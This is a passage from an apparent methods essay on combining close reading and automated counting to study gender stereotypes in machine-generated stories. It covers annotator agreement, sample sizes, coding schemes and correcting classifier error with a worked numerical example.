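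Even agreement among several readers can be misleading. In the same study, three people compared pairs of texts and chose the more stereotyped one. They agreed substantially, with kappas of 0.66 for English and 0.69 for Hindi. But before they started, they studied examples with the correct answers. In one, a male bus conductor who skips small talk counted as a stereotype of men. Someone who had not seen that example might have thought he was just tired. The readers also had to choose one text from each pair, even if neither seemed stereotyped.

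They agreed more often about female characters than about male ones. Perhaps people recognise stereotypes of women more easily. If so, readers will tend to overlook stereotypes of men.

### Combining reading and counting

Reading can reveal a pattern and counting can show how common it is, so it makes sense to combine them. One way is to read a random sample, write codes for the patterns in it, have a second reader apply the codes, count the patterns across the full set of stories, and read the stories where the count and the readers disagree. Researchers have tested parts of this procedure, but none of the studies discussed here did all of it on one set of generated stories.

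The sample should be random, so that the most striking stories don't dominate, and large enough to reveal recurring plots. If 5 percent of the stories share a plot, a random sample of 60 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one. Recognising a pattern usually takes more than one example, and a 95 percent chance of finding at least three would require about 125 stories. Shieh and colleagues developed their definitions of tropes by reading, but they chose stories with the most common names, so their study doesn't test reading a random sample.

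Next, the reader turns each pattern into a code that someone else can apply. For the lighthouse story, "Another character has the final say over the main character's decisions" is a better code than "Anna is weak" because two people can check it against the text. The *ProxAnn* experiment is the closest test of this step. Hoyle and colleagues included six categories from Wikipedia's own labels as a benchmark, and the ratings for these categories reached an alpha of 0.80. People can evidently name a clear category from examples and apply it consistently to new texts. But each person applied their own name for the category, which is easier than applying someone else's, and encyclopedia articles are more straightforward than fiction.

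The second reader should work on new stories without seeing the first reader's answers. Where possible, the researchers should also hide or swap the characters' genders, so that the readers' expectations about women and men have less influence. When Muthukumarana and colleagues tested agreement about bedtime stories, their three readers agreed fairly well. If readers can't agree on a code, the researchers should rewrite it before using software to count anything.

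The best way to count depends on the code. Pronouns are a good guide to who appears, and a word list may be enough for communion, since it matched the readers' judgements reasonably well in the bedtime stories. A word list would not be enough for agency or anything that depends on the plot. For the lighthouse code, a researcher would need a language model that read whole stories and answered the same question as the human readers.

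The last step prevents a mistake that a large number of stories can't fix. Suppose a program searches for stories in which another character has the final say, and readers then check random samples of the flagged and unflagged stories. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Stories about heroines | Stories about heroes |
|---|---|---|
| Stories the program flags | 20% | 15% |
| Flagged stories that really have the pattern | 80% | 80% |
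| Other stories that also have the pattern | 5% | 10% |
| Estimated true share | 20% | 20.5% |

For the heroines, the true share is 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.20. The same calculation for the heroes gives 0.205. The program's gap of five percentage points nearly disappears because the program missed the pattern more often in stories about heroes. Reading only the flagged stories would not have revealed this, since the program's flags were correct equally often for both groups.

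Shieh and colleagues did a version of this step when they checked their software against hand-labelled stories and trained it further on its errors. That worked well for gender references, but a shift of power in a plot is much harder to identify.

Hoyle and colleagues also read the texts behind disagreements in *ProxAnn*, which helped them find the causes. When people disagreed with one another, the topic was often too broad or mixed several themes. When people agreed with one another but not with the software, the software was more likely to be at fault. LDA had sometimes assigned a text entirely to one topic only because no other topic fitted better. Researchers studying stories could use the same distinction to decide whether to rewrite the code or change the program.
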